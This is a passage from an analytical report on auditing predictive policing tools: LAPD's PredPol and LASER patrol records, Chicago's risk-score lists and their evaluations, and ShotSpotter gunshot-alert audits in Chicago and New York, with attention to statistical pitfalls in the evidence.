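The longest 5 percent of visits therefore took up at least 49 percent of the time and raised the average to more than six times the length of a typical visit. The records of these visits are also the least reliable. Five were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, but according to their logs, the officers were on calls elsewhere, often some distance away, and the inspectors never found the reason for the discrepancy. Two boxes that contained police facilities accounted for 30 percent of the visits longer than an hour.

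In the earlier trial, officers averaged 20 minutes per stop. They logged those stops themselves, so the average left out cars that only drove through. Excluding visits of a minute or less raises the January 2019 average to between 10 and 12 minutes, about half the trial average.

The inspectors concluded that the effect on people in most boxes was limited, since cars mostly drove past and came only a few times a month. In MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said she was disappointed that the inspectors had left out the programs' impact on human and civil rights. The dosage records could not have shown that impact, because a locator does not record whom the officers stopped. If the visits were too short to bother anyone, they may well have been too short to deter theft.

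### Crime inside and outside the zones

With LASER the inspectors did compare dosage and crime, after leaving out the parked cars in the three zones with police facilities. From 2017 to 2018 dosage rose 5 percent. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. By quarter the two hardly seem related:

| 2018, compared with the same quarter of 2017 | Dosage in zones | Violent crime in zones |
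|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +23% | −2% |
| Second quarter | +17% | no change |
| Third quarter | no change | −10% |
| Fourth quarter | −17% | −9% |

Results by Area were no clearer. In Newton, dosage (patrol time in the zones) rose 30 percent and violent crime in the zones fell 23 percent, while in Olympic both rose 5 percent. Crime trends were better inside the zones than outside in seven of 13 Areas, and the same or worse in the other six. The best evidence for the program is that violent crime fell by at least 3 percent in all but one of the Areas where dosage rose by more than 10 percent, but in most Areas crime was falling outside the zones too.

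The best available comparison for the zones is the rest of each Area, which gives a rough idea of how much crime the zones would have had without the patrols. If the zones had 1,000 violent crimes in 2017, their actual trend would give 950 in 2018, and the trend outside would give 960. The apparent effect is ten crimes, but a yearly count of around 1,000 commonly varies by about 30 through chance alone. The zones also might not have followed the trend outside, because analysts had picked them for having the most gun crime. The comparison would have been good if the police had left a random half of the zones unpatrolled.

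### Newton's fall in homicides

The case for LASER rested mainly on Newton, the first Area to use it. Newton had 39 homicides in 2010, 36 in 2011 and 16 in 2012, its lowest number ever. The program started there in September 2011, and Justice & Security Strategies, which co-designed it, credited it with the drop.

A place picked for an unusually bad result, as Newton was for its shootings, will tend to look better the next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If 21 identical Areas each rolled ten dice a year to decide their number of homicides, the average would be 35, but the unluckiest Area would probably have about 45. If that Area then adopted a program that did nothing, the best guess for its next roll would be 35, a fall of more than a fifth.

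Newton had been near the top of the list for years, so most of its violence in 2011 was not a fluke. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain a drop from 36 to 16. Something probably did change in 2012, but other things besides LASER could have changed that year. In 2013, when Newton was the only Area with LASER, homicides fell by 16 percent citywide, according to figures from LAist. LAist (2015) also reported that Newton and the harbor area had the city's biggest jump in murders that year, four years after LASER began in Newton. Either LASER had stopped working, other causes were stronger, or it had never been the main reason for the fall.

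The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative* used a better test than comparing three yearly totals. The researchers fitted a trend to each Area's monthly crime figures from January 2006 and checked whether it changed after September 2011. In Newton, the trend in violent crime shifted downward by 5.4 crimes a month, and the trend in homicides by 22.6 percent a month. A homicide rate falling by 22.6 percent a month would drop by more than 90 percent in ten months, which suggests that the estimate reflected a few small numbers. Gun crime, the program's target, showed no statistically significant change.

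The researchers ran the same test on 18 other Areas and reported that the declines had not occurred there. In a footnote, however, they mentioned four trends in places without LASER that did resemble Newton's, which they had examined and dismissed as statistical artifacts. They may have been right about all four, but then the change in Newton's trend could be an artifact too.

A year later two of the researchers looked at smaller districts within the Areas. Uchida and Swatt's *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (2013) found that gun crime fell only in districts that had both the list of offenders and the patrolled hotspots, which counts in favor of the patrols. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood* summary rates the study "moderately rigorous" and gives the extra fall as 7.2 percent a month over the first ten months. But those districts were in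 the program's hotspots because they had the most gun crime, so regression to the mean would be strongest there.

### Where the 7.4 percent comes from

In the PredPol trial, a random draw determined which map was used each day. This removes regression to the mean and most other sources of bias. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the trial "very rigorous" on its *Micro Places* page, and the trial deserves that rating for its test of accuracy. The claim that the software cut crime by 7.4 percent is weaker, because it does not come directly from the random draw.

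The researchers fitted a line relating the number of crimes in the Area each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On the algorithm's days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4 percent, compared with no patrol in the boxes rather than with patrol guided by the analyst's map. On the analyst's days, the slope was about half as steep and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

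Officers were randomly assigned a map, but not the amount of time they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had time between calls. They had less time on days with many break-ins, so busy days would combine many crimes with few patrol minutes even if the patrols deterred nobody. The researchers pointed out that such variation affects both maps alike, which is a good but partial answer. If busy days explained everything, the slopes for the two maps should be equally steep. They weren't, but the estimates are so uncertain that a gap that large would turn up by chance about four times in ten.

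A simpler comparison is the number of crimes on each kind of day. In Foothill there were 346 on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In Southwest there were 981 and 986, on 117 days each. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. Overall, the algorithm's days had about 1 percent fewer crimes, and chance could easily move that figure by 3 percentage points in either direction. The fitted lines imply a gap of about 4 percent, which these counts can neither confirm nor rule out.

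Longer trials would help, but small boxes make them hard to run. Most boxes have no crime in a given 12-hour period, whether or not a patrol car comes, so there are few crimes to count. Taylor and Ratcliffe examined alternative designs in *Was the pope to blame?* and found only one with an acceptable chance of detecting an effect. That design used larger areas with more crime.

Even if the trial's estimate of one crime prevented per 1,000 minutes of patrol is exactly right, patrols in the boxes would have prevented little crime in Los Angeles by 2019. During the trial, officers spent about ten hours a day in the boxes of each Area. In January 2019 the locators recorded about two hours a day per Area, including drive-throughs and cars parked at police buildings. That much patrol would prevent less than one crime a week in each Area, a reduction of about 1.4 percent, which would be too small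 to detect in the city's crime figures.

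## A model that changed faster than it was evaluated: Chicago's risk scores

An analyst in Los Angeles could calculate a chronic offender's score by hand, but only a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology could calculate Chicago's scores. The team scored almost 400,000 people, and between 2012 and 2019 it produced six versions of the model with $3.8 million in federal grants.

The first five versions were called the Strategic Subject List and scored each person's risk, over 18 months, of becoming a "party to violence," the police term for the victim or the offender in a shooting. Scores in version 5 ranged from 0 to 500. The sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, came into use on January 9, 2019, and sorted people into five tiers. According to the Chicago Police Department, people in the top tier had a 27 to 35 percent chance of being involved in a shooting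 or homicide, compared with at most 1 percent for people in the bottom tier.

Version 5 had eight inputs. Two were counts of the times the person had been the victim of a shooting and of an aggravated assault or battery, and three were arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs. The others were gang affiliation, age at the latest arrest (younger people scored higher) and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. Version 6 dropped gang affiliation and drug arrests. The formula did not use race or sex, though both appear in the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the data set that the city published without names.

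The institute's researchers knew the formula but worked on records without names, so they did not know whose records they were. The police could not run the formula themselves. Police staff matched the scores to names and then put them on a dashboard that anyone in the department could open.

### Who got a score

The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, for any offense. Victims with no arrest got no score. The police said this was because they give a permanent number to each person they arrest and fingerprint, but not to victims. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out that a driver arrested for speeding could therefore have a score while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested had none.

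This gap was odd because the model left out some of the people with the strongest known sign of risk. Past shootings were the most important input. According to a press analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, being the victim of a shooting or assault predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for weapons possession did.

In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at the nonprofit research organization RAND, counted 405 homicides in Chicago from March 2013 to March 2014. Of the victims, 85 (21 percent) had no criminal record. A model limited to people with an arrest in the last four years would have missed those 85, and probably others whose arrests were older.

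Whether the gap harmed anyone depends on how the police used the scores. In the Custom Notification Program, for example, police and outreach workers visited people at home, warned them about the risks they were running and offered social services. Victims without a score had one less chance of getting that help. But a visit could also lead to harsher charges at a later arrest, and that risk was lower for people without a score.

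Adding victims' records narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate model trained on the arrest and victimization records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 percent were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. But Black male victims were more likely than other victims to have had enough contact with police for the model to make a prediction.

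### Scores that outlived their forecast

The inspector general found in a 2020 advisory that the police had not updated the risk scores between August 2016 and January 2019. As of July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

Version 5's forecasts, made in August 2016, covered the 18 months to February 2018, but officers continued to see them for another 11 months. The scores were out of date well before February 2018. If a man survived a shooting in 2017, his score did not change, even though being shot counted more than anything else in the formula. People first arrested in 2017 had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble since 2013 kept theirs.

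The inspector general's staff also found impossible records. Some listed crimes committed by people after they had died, and others listed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. Some records lacked the age at latest arrest, which could change a score considerably. Anyone with the data can find such errors without knowing the formula. The office acknowledged that they affected only a small percentage of people. It called the scores unreliable, explaining that it meant they were an inadequate basis for police work and was not claiming to have tested the predictions statistically.

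### What commanders believed

The office compared what police staff told it about the scores with the data. Of the 398,684 people in the version 5 data, the police had identified 64,947, or 16.3 percent, as confirmed gang members. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent were gang members or associates. An officer responsible for a district's intelligence said that everyone with a score was a gang member.

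These are two people in a large department, and the commander's category was broader than the one in the data because it included associates. Even so, no plausible number of associates would raise 16 percent to 95. An officer who shared the commander's belief could take any score on the dashboard as a sign of gang membership, which the police's own data did not support for more than 330,000 people.

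The mistake was easy to make because the department had written training material for its commanders only once, for version 3, and two commanders told the office that they knew of no formal training. The material listed arrests alongside other parties to violence as an input, which was no longer true by version 5.

Staff accounts of the scores' purpose also differed from the written orders. Several employees, including a bureau chief, said the model existed only to choose people for home visits. The Chicago Police Department likewise said on its website that the risk model never entered into any enforcement decision. Yet under a department order, a high score could be one of ten criteria for a program in which police and prosecutors choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. The order still referred to the Strategic Subject List in August 2019, seven months after the new model had replaced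 it, so the website may have been literally correct about the new model.

Senior technical staff also told the office that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the police had signed a data-sharing agreement with the Cook County sheriff in July 2015, and the sheriff's office used the scores in two anti-violence programs. The police sometimes sent prosecutors records that included a defendant's score. The inspector general's staff obtained more than eight months of emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings, and some of the emails mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score.

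The staff who ran the dashboard may have known only who could log in to it, so nobody needs to have lied. But since March 2015 officers had been writing scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and the department did not monitor how those agencies used the scores. This is a good reason for auditors to look beyond interviews with the people in charge of a system.

### Arrests without convictions

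A person could get a score, or a higher one, because of an arrest that never led to a conviction. The office considered this unfair. A score could lead to a home visit, and the visit could lead to harsher charges the next time police arrested the person, so the office wrote that the program "may have resulted in interventions which effectively punished" people for crimes of which no court had convicted them. AP's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* quoted the end of that sentence without the "may have," but the office had identified this possibility from the department's orders and did not report how many people, if any, it had affected.

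The office also argued that counting such arrests could make the data inaccurate, because the model assumed that the people arrested had committed the crimes. This argument is weaker, because an arrest can help a model predict risk without any assumption of guilt. If police arrest a man after a gunfight and release him because no witness will testify, he may well be in danger of being shot, whatever he did. But if arrests mostly reflect where officers patrol, the dropped cases would be better evidence about the police than about the people arrested.

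One could settle the question by scoring the same people twice, once using all arrests and once using only convictions, and checking which scores better identified people who were later shot. The office reported no such test, and in a footnote it declined to say whether an arrest alone predicts involvement in a shooting. It explained that its recommendation was meant to protect the rights of the people scored.

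The case against counting these arrests seems best made on grounds of fairness. Even if men acquitted of robbery are more likely than others to be involved in a shooting, it is wrong to charge them more harshly because of the robbery. The office recommended that a model treat an arrest that led to a conviction differently from one that did not, and take account of whether prosecutors had ever brought charges. It did not ask the police to ignore arrests until the courts had finished, which would have delayed the data too long for an 18-month forecast.

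### RAND's test of version 1

Version 1 was much simpler than its successors and only tried to predict who would be a victim of homicide. It used two counts of a person's links to homicide victims, both based on people whom police had arrested together. If police arrested Ann with Ben, and someone later killed Ben, Ann had a first-degree link. If police had also arrested Carl with Ann, Carl had a second-degree link. The counts covered five years and gave recent links more weight.

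The police planned to list the 20 people with the highest scores in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone above a cutoff. Staff at headquarters then changed the list based on their own intelligence. On March 26, 2013, it had 426 names.

Saunders and colleagues studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people over the next year. The police would not choose names at random, but the quota of 20 per district and the changes at headquarters had kept many people with similar scores off the list. For comparison, the researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and police contacts. After weighting, the comparison group provided about as much information as a sample of 273 people.

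The last column of the results table gives the range of effects consistent with the data at the 95 percent confidence level, calculated from the published standard errors. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Outcome within a year | Odds for people on the list, relative to the comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
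| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.7 |

The researchers concluded that being on the list made people neither more nor less likely to become victims. The estimates fit that conclusion, but their ranges are wide. The list could have cut the odds of being shot by more than half, or raised them by three-quarters, and the study would probably not have detected it. Only three people on the list died by homicide that year, out of 405 homicides in the city, which is far too few to show whether the program saved anyone.

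Their citywide test had the same difficulty. Homicides fell by about four a month from April 2013, just after the list came out. But when the researchers reran the test as if the program had started in each of the previous six months, they found a fall of four to six a month every time, so homicides were already falling. It would also have been hard for a program covering 426 people to change a citywide total that averaged 38 a month.

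The clearest result was that people on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as those in the matched group, although this rests on only nine arrests in the first group and five in the second. The police said this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers found no sign that the list had caused more shootings, but they couldn't rule this out because the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Headquarters staff had also used intelligence that was not in the data to choose names, so they may have picked people they already suspected.

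The better evidence on why the program did so little came from studying how police used the list. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and sat in on 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer to headquarters for crime in their districts. In more than two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Headquarters had given commanders almost no instructions on what to do with the names, so most told their officers to contact the people listed, at home or when they happened to notice them. Only one district sent letters warning people of their risk. As with the PredPol boxes in Los Angeles, the lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence about the forecasts.

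### The versions nobody tested

When the study appeared in August 2016, it described the model as being in its fourth version, but the police announced that they were already using the fifth. The table shows the versions alongside the evaluations.

| Version | In use | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List issued March 2013 | RAND, August 2016 |
| 2 to 4 | Between 2013 and 2016 | None |
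| 5 | By August 2016, until January 2019 | None |
| 6 (Crime and Victimization Risk Model) | January to November 2019 | RAND, December 2019 |

The police dismissed the findings, saying in a statement quoted by Chicago magazine that version 5 was more than three times as accurate as the version RAND had reviewed. Jessica Saunders replied that a better list would probably not change the findings. She said "it almost doesn't matter how good the list is" because the police had no plan for the people on it.

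The police claim that the model had improved is believable. In version 1, 6.8 percent of the people on the list were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year, which would be about 10 percent over 18 months. The institute reported 29 percent over 18 months for the top 400 people in a later version, nearly three times the rate. Part of the improvement may come from counting only the top scorers, since the first list included people with lower scores to fill the district quotas. But Saunders and her colleagues had tested what happened when police used version 1, not how accurate it was, and the police reply did not address that.

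Her argument holds for version 5 only if police were still doing as little with the names as in 2013, but by then they had a formal program of home visits. Nobody measured whether version 5 combined with the visits prevented shootings.

Counting arrests as correct predictions, as the police and the institute did, is also a problem. If detectives look for suspects on the list, the people on it will be arrested more often, so the model will seem more accurate the more the police rely on it. Patrols can have the opposite effect on a burglary forecast, making a good one look wrong. Heller and colleagues avoided the problem with arrests by predicting only who would be shot.

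Other police figures lacked a denominator. According to RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016), the police said that three out of four people shot in 2016 were on a list of more than 1,000 names. That can hardly be right for such a short list. Even at the top tier's highest rate, 35 percent, 1,000 people would produce 350 victims and offenders in 18 months, and Chicago had 773 homicides in 2016 alone, with many more people wounded. The police were presumably counting a much larger group. Upturn (2017), a research group's analysis of the published scores, still left open whether the list held 426, 1,400 or 30,000 people. The size matters because 79 percent of the homicide victims in RAND's study had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a criminal history would include about three in four victims without any model.

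RAND's second evaluation appeared in *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), a wider study of the technology in the city's district crime centers. AP reported that the researchers did not have detailed information about the formula. They thought the model might be able to identify people at higher risk of becoming victims, but that the scores went out of date quickly and took a long time to update. A summary on the website redshiftzero adds that each run took many months and had to be done at the institute. National Academies slides on the program describe the last version as largely a system for predicting victims, "with interventions never well-defined or managed." The police said they ended the program after RAND's review. The report was published on December 3, 2019, a month after the scores were discontinued.

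Neither evaluation was published while police were using the version it covered. An evaluation that takes three years will always describe an old version of a model that changes every year. Outside testers of AI models face the same problem. But the pace of change does not explain what happened to version 5, which stayed in use with the same scores for 29 months. RAND had a contract to evaluate it, and the terms of a federal grant called for the work.

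The police could have run a basic test of the model's forecasts with little effort by keeping a copy of the August 2016 scores, waiting until February 2018, and counting how many of the people with the highest scores had been shot. They had the names and the shooting reports, and did not need the formula. Home visits might have protected some people, which would have made the forecasts look a little worse than they were, and the count could not have shown whether the visits worked. Still, 11 months before replacing the model, the police would have known how good its forecasts were.

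## Counting results: gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

When ShotSpotter reports gunfire, police send officers to look, and the officers report what they found. Most alerts therefore have a recorded result, something Chicago's police never had for their risk scores. Auditors in Chicago and New York counted these results and found evidence of gun crime for roughly one alert in ten. It is much harder to work out how many of the other alerts were mistakes.

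### From a bang to a patrol car

SoundThinking, called ShotSpotter until 2023, locates a bang mainly by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors. If it reaches one sensor a second before another, the source is about 1,100 feet closer to the first. All the points that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the bang came from where the two cross.

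A company employee has about a minute to review each sound the software flags by listening to the recording, looking at its waveform and checking how many sensors picked it up. According to the Associated Press, the company instructs reviewers to consider whether the pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they are 100 percent certain. Reviewers reject most of the sounds. A more lenient reviewer will miss fewer shootings but send officers to more firecrackers.

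In Chicago, once a police analyst forwarded an accepted alert, the city's emergency dispatchers gave it an event number and sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Afterward, the officers reported an outcome code. If they found evidence of a crime, the code named the offense, such as reckless firearm discharge. If they found nothing to write up, they used a miscellaneous code such as "no person can be found."

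### One count, two totals

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined every alert that led to a dispatch from January 1, 2020 to May 31, 2021.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Non-criminal incident, such as a traffic crash | 287 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
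| Miscellaneous | 36,039 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| None recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% | |
| Total | 50,176 | 100% | 41,830 alerts |

The report's summary mixes up the two totals. It says that "4,556 of those 41,830 dispositions" indicated a gun crime, and calls this 9.1 percent of police responses. The correct share is 10.9 percent, the figure given 11 pages later. The 9.1 percent is the share of all 50,176 alerts, and Babwin (2021), in *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, paired it with that total.

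Officers recorded a gun crime in 9.1 percent of all dispatches. This is a minimum, because it counts every missing outcome as if officers had found nothing. Among dispatches with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 percent, which holds for all alerts only if the missing outcomes were similar. The choice between the two figures matters little here. Even if all 8,346 missing outcomes had been gun crimes, the rate would be 25.7 percent.

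The total also includes up to 8,379 alerts tagged as duplicates in the dispatchers' database. The office kept them because some had event numbers that it needed to find related stops. If a single gunfight set off two alerts and officers wrote one crime report, the other alert would look like a wasted trip. The number of duplicates is so close to the number of missing outcomes that they may be mostly the same records. If they are, 10.9 percent is the better rate, but the office did not address this.

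The office also used some judgment in counting gun crimes. It included every homicide, although about one in ten Chicago homicides in 2020 was not a shooting. It also included 239 cases of illegal handgun possession, in which the person caught may not have fired, but left out 766 reports of criminal damage to vehicles and other property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. Adding all of those reports would raise the 10.9 percent figure to 12.7 percent.

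### Stops, and reasons for stops

The dispatchers' records did not show whom officers had stopped. The police keep stop reports in a separate database, and their rules require officers to write the event number on each one. The office used this number to join the two agencies' records. It found stop reports for 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, covering 1,740 people. Officers patted someone down after 825 of those alerts, arrested someone after 244 and recovered a gun after 152.

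Matching stop reports to gunshot alerts by event number was unreliable. Event numbers have ten digits, but officers had written only the last five on about 80 percent of the matched reports, so the office's staff had to reconstruct the rest. To find stops that the matching had missed, they searched officers' written accounts for "spotter" and "SST," the dispatchers' abbreviation for ShotSpotter. They found 1,366 more reports, filed under 917 event numbers. The search for "SST" also returned false matches from misspellings such as "asisst" and "invesstigation."

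The staff read 72 of these reports, one chosen at random for each of six quarters in each of the 12 districts with sensors. Thirteen gave the correct number for a specific alert, but the officer had filed the stop under a different number. At that rate, the join missed roughly 250 reports, give or take about 120. Even if all 917 event numbers belonged to separate alerts, the share of alerts with a documented stop would rise only from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. These figures exclude stops that officers never wrote up, which nobody can count.

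In ten of the 72 reports, officers who were not responding to an alert cited the number of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. One officer, patrolling an area "known for its high volume" of alerts, patted down a nervous man in a parked car and found no weapon. Others stopped a man who had sworn at them, explaining that because of the many alerts nearby they thought the heavy object in his pocket might be a gun. The object was not a gun. Only one of the ten stops is known to have led to an arrest, of a man who dropped a gun as he ran.

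Under US law, being in a high-crime area does not justify a stop on its own, but it can count toward the reasonable suspicion that officers need. The office warned that its examples could not show how common the practice was, but they do reveal a problem that the data join could not have found. An area can become known for frequent alerts even if officers found nothing after most of them, and only areas with sensors can get that reputation.

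### The company's reply

SoundThinking argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is not false merely because officers found no evidence. The shooter may have picked up the casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. This is correct, and the inspector general had not called such alerts false. Officers closed 29,480 alerts as "other police service," which leaves open whether anyone fired a gun, and only 585 as "not bona fide." Based on these records, real gunfire could have caused anywhere from about a tenth of the alerts to nearly all of them.

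ShotSpotter puts its accuracy at 97 percent and its false positive rate at 0.5 percent across all customers. Both figures depend on what police departments tell the company. ShotSpotter (2021) described the 97 percent as "derived directly from police department reports," and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which the company commissioned, confirmed it "based on client reports." But officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, so they have no error to report. If an alert counts as correct unless someone reports an error, a high accuracy rate is almost guaranteed.

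Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) objected that the company's methods for producing such figures lacked scientific rigor. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argued that the company had largely skipped the validation tests expected of a forensic method. The Chicago records allow a rough check of the claimed error rate. If it were 0.5 percent, about 250 of the 50,176 alerts would have been false. Officers marked more than twice that many as not bona fide, and that count includes only the alerts they were willing to rule out.

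The company also objects that the records were incomplete. The inspector general agreed, concluding that it might not be possible at present to tell whether ShotSpotter was worth the money. But the office's caveat was about stops. It said that if missing or unmatched stop reports partly explained its results, police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis." That is a good reason to distrust the 2.1 percent figure, but it matters much less for the 9.1 percent figure, which could not have exceeded 25.7 percent whatever the missing outcomes were. Poor police records are at least as serious a problem for the company, because its accuracy figures rely on what police report.

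The inspector general made no recommendations. Its conclusion was that the available data did not show a clear benefit to law enforcement, from a system on which the city had signed a $33 million contract. (In November 2026 Chicago was still choosing a replacement, according to Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.)

### A contract that ignored false alarms

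Between 2014 and mid-2023, New York's police paid the company $45.4 million. In a June 2024 audit, the New York City Comptroller found that the invoices were accurate but that the police took an average of 94 days to pay them, when the limit was 30 days. The sensors generally covered the areas with the most shootings. Exceptions included a Bronx precinct that had the sixth-most shootings in the city in 2014 but got no sensors until 2016, a year after several precincts with fewer shootings.

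The auditors' main criticism was of the contract's performance target. Each month, in each borough, the company had to score at least 90 percent on this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed shootings} + \text{shootings dismissed as other noise}}$$

The company's formula counts every alert as a success, so false alarms raise its score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five other shootings, for a score of 105 out of 135, or 78 percent. If its reviewers had also sent alerts for 165 car backfires, the score would have been 270 out of 300, or 90 percent.

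The formula also counts a shooting as missed only if the police know that it happened, but counts an alert as a success even if officers found nothing. If 20 percent of the 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, which is about the highest monthly rate the auditors found citywide, then the system detected 21 confirmed shootings in Manhattan that month and missed 30.

The auditors first checked how many alerts were confirmed shootings in July 2022, the month with the lowest contract score that fiscal year, and September 2022, the latest month available. The rates were so low that the auditors added January to June 2023. Over the eight months, 1,055 of 8,317 alerts were confirmed shootings, or 12.7 percent. The auditors had not picked the months at random, so they warned against applying the results to other periods.

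July 2022, the worst month by the contract's formula, had the highest share of alerts confirmed as shootings of the eight months, at 20 percent. Strict reviewing could explain this, since strict reviewers miss more shootings but send officers on fewer wasted trips. From January 2023 the company met its target in every borough, while the share of confirmed alerts ranged from 8 to 13 percent. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but there may also have been fewer shootings to confirm.

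### Confirmed, unconfirmed, unfounded

The two cities' rates look similar, but the auditors counted different things.

| | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 17 months, January 2020 to May 2021 | Eight months between July 2022 and June 2023 |
| Alerts | 50,176, including duplicates | 8,317, without duplicates |
| What counts as a result | A crime report that probably involves a gun | A gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call about a shooting |
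| Alerts with a result | 4,556 (9.1%, or 10.9% of those with an outcome) | 1,055 (12.7%) |
| Alerts that officers judged false | 585 (1.4% of those with an outcome) | 47 in June 2023 (5%) |

In New York, a 911 call about a shooting was enough to confirm an alert. In Chicago, officers who found nothing at the scene probably would not have written a crime report based only on a call. New York's higher confirmation rate therefore doesn't show that the system worked better there.

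New York's police, however, separated alerts they could not confirm from those they judged to be something else, such as firecrackers. In June 2023 they received 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, could not confirm 771 and ruled out 47 as unfounded. The unfounded alerts alone made up 5 percent of the total, ten times the false positive rate that the company claims across all its customers. Firecrackers may have made June's rate unusually high, but the 771 unconfirmed alerts probably included some false ones too.

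Brad Lander, then the New York City comptroller, publicly treated unconfirmed alerts as false. He told CBS News that the system "got it wrong 87 percent of the time," and in February 2025 his office again described the 87 percent as false positives. But that figure includes the 82 percent of alerts that were unconfirmed, and nobody knows how many of those were gunfire. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), two board members and the chief executive of SoundThinking, rightly objected to counting unconfirmed alerts as false, although they blamed the audit, which had kept the categories separate.

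The same uncertainty affects the audit's estimate of wasted time. Officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm, counting one officer per alert. That time was wasted if most of the alerts were firecrackers, but if they were real shots, officers were responding as the city would want them to after a 911 call.

The police argued that later investigation might confirm more shootings, but they did not track whether it did. They also pointed out that the auditors had not proposed a better standard. They agreed to two of the five recommendations, to pay invoices on time and to hold the company to its 90 percent target. They rejected the most important one, to do a fuller evaluation before renewing the contract, saying there was no time. The auditors replied that almost six months remained. In February 2025 the police renewed the contract for three years, at about $21.8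 million according to SoundThinking (2025).

### The missing comparison with 911 calls

The police say the system's main benefit is speed. The auditors found that in June 2023 officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Public data had suggested a gap of about five minutes, but that comparison included 911 calls of many kinds, such as robberies.

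The police objected that the auditors' gap of 1 minute 38 seconds left out the time people take to call. They were right, but the gap also left out the 43 seconds the company took to send an alert. Officers arrived 4 minutes 33 seconds after the shot when they had an alert, and 5 minutes 28 seconds plus the caller's delay when they had a call. Alerts therefore saved 55 seconds plus that delay, or about three minutes if people wait two minutes to call.

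Alerts also help when nobody calls 911. The company claims that more than 80 percent of gunfire goes unreported. The Chicago report cited a 2016 Brookings Institution study in which 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. But that study used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire, so any false alerts would make people seem less likely to call than they are. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 (27 percent) had no 911 call. The true share is probably higher, because a call was one way to confirm an alert.

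Cities are still deciding whether to pay for the system, and Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, noted that there was still limited data to show that it is effective. Neither audit compared the alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, which would help show how reliable the alerts are. If officers find evidence after one call in ten, an alert is about as reliable as a caller, and the low rate for alerts mostly reflects how little evidence shootings leave behind. If they find it after four in ten, many of the alerts are probably false. Chicago's inspector general could have made this comparison, because the city's dispatchers store 911 calls in the same database as the alerts.

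## Access: records, staff, the model and published policies

The auditors obtained their counts of gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York from police and dispatch records. They could not have worked out any of these counts using only the police's published policy on gunshot detection.

The table lists six kinds of access, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest by how much an auditor can test independently. Its examples use the imaginary town whose police send officers to ten marked blocks every evening.

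| Kind of access | In the imaginary town | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A page on the town's website | Whether it covers every topic the law requires and agrees with other public documents |
| Internal documents | Orders, training slides, the contract with the software company | Whether officers have clear instructions, and what the company has promised |
| Operating databases | The log of visits to marked blocks | How often officers went, and for how long |
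| Field staff | Patrol officers and the analyst who prints the map | Why officers skipped eight of the ten blocks |
| Vendor data | The company's own record of forecasts and car positions | Whether the town's log is right |
| The model's formulas and code | The rule that picks the blocks | Whether the software calculates what its makers intended |

Auditors with strong access still need the weaker kinds. An auditor who had read all of the code but not the patrol log would not know whether officers went to the blocks the software flagged.

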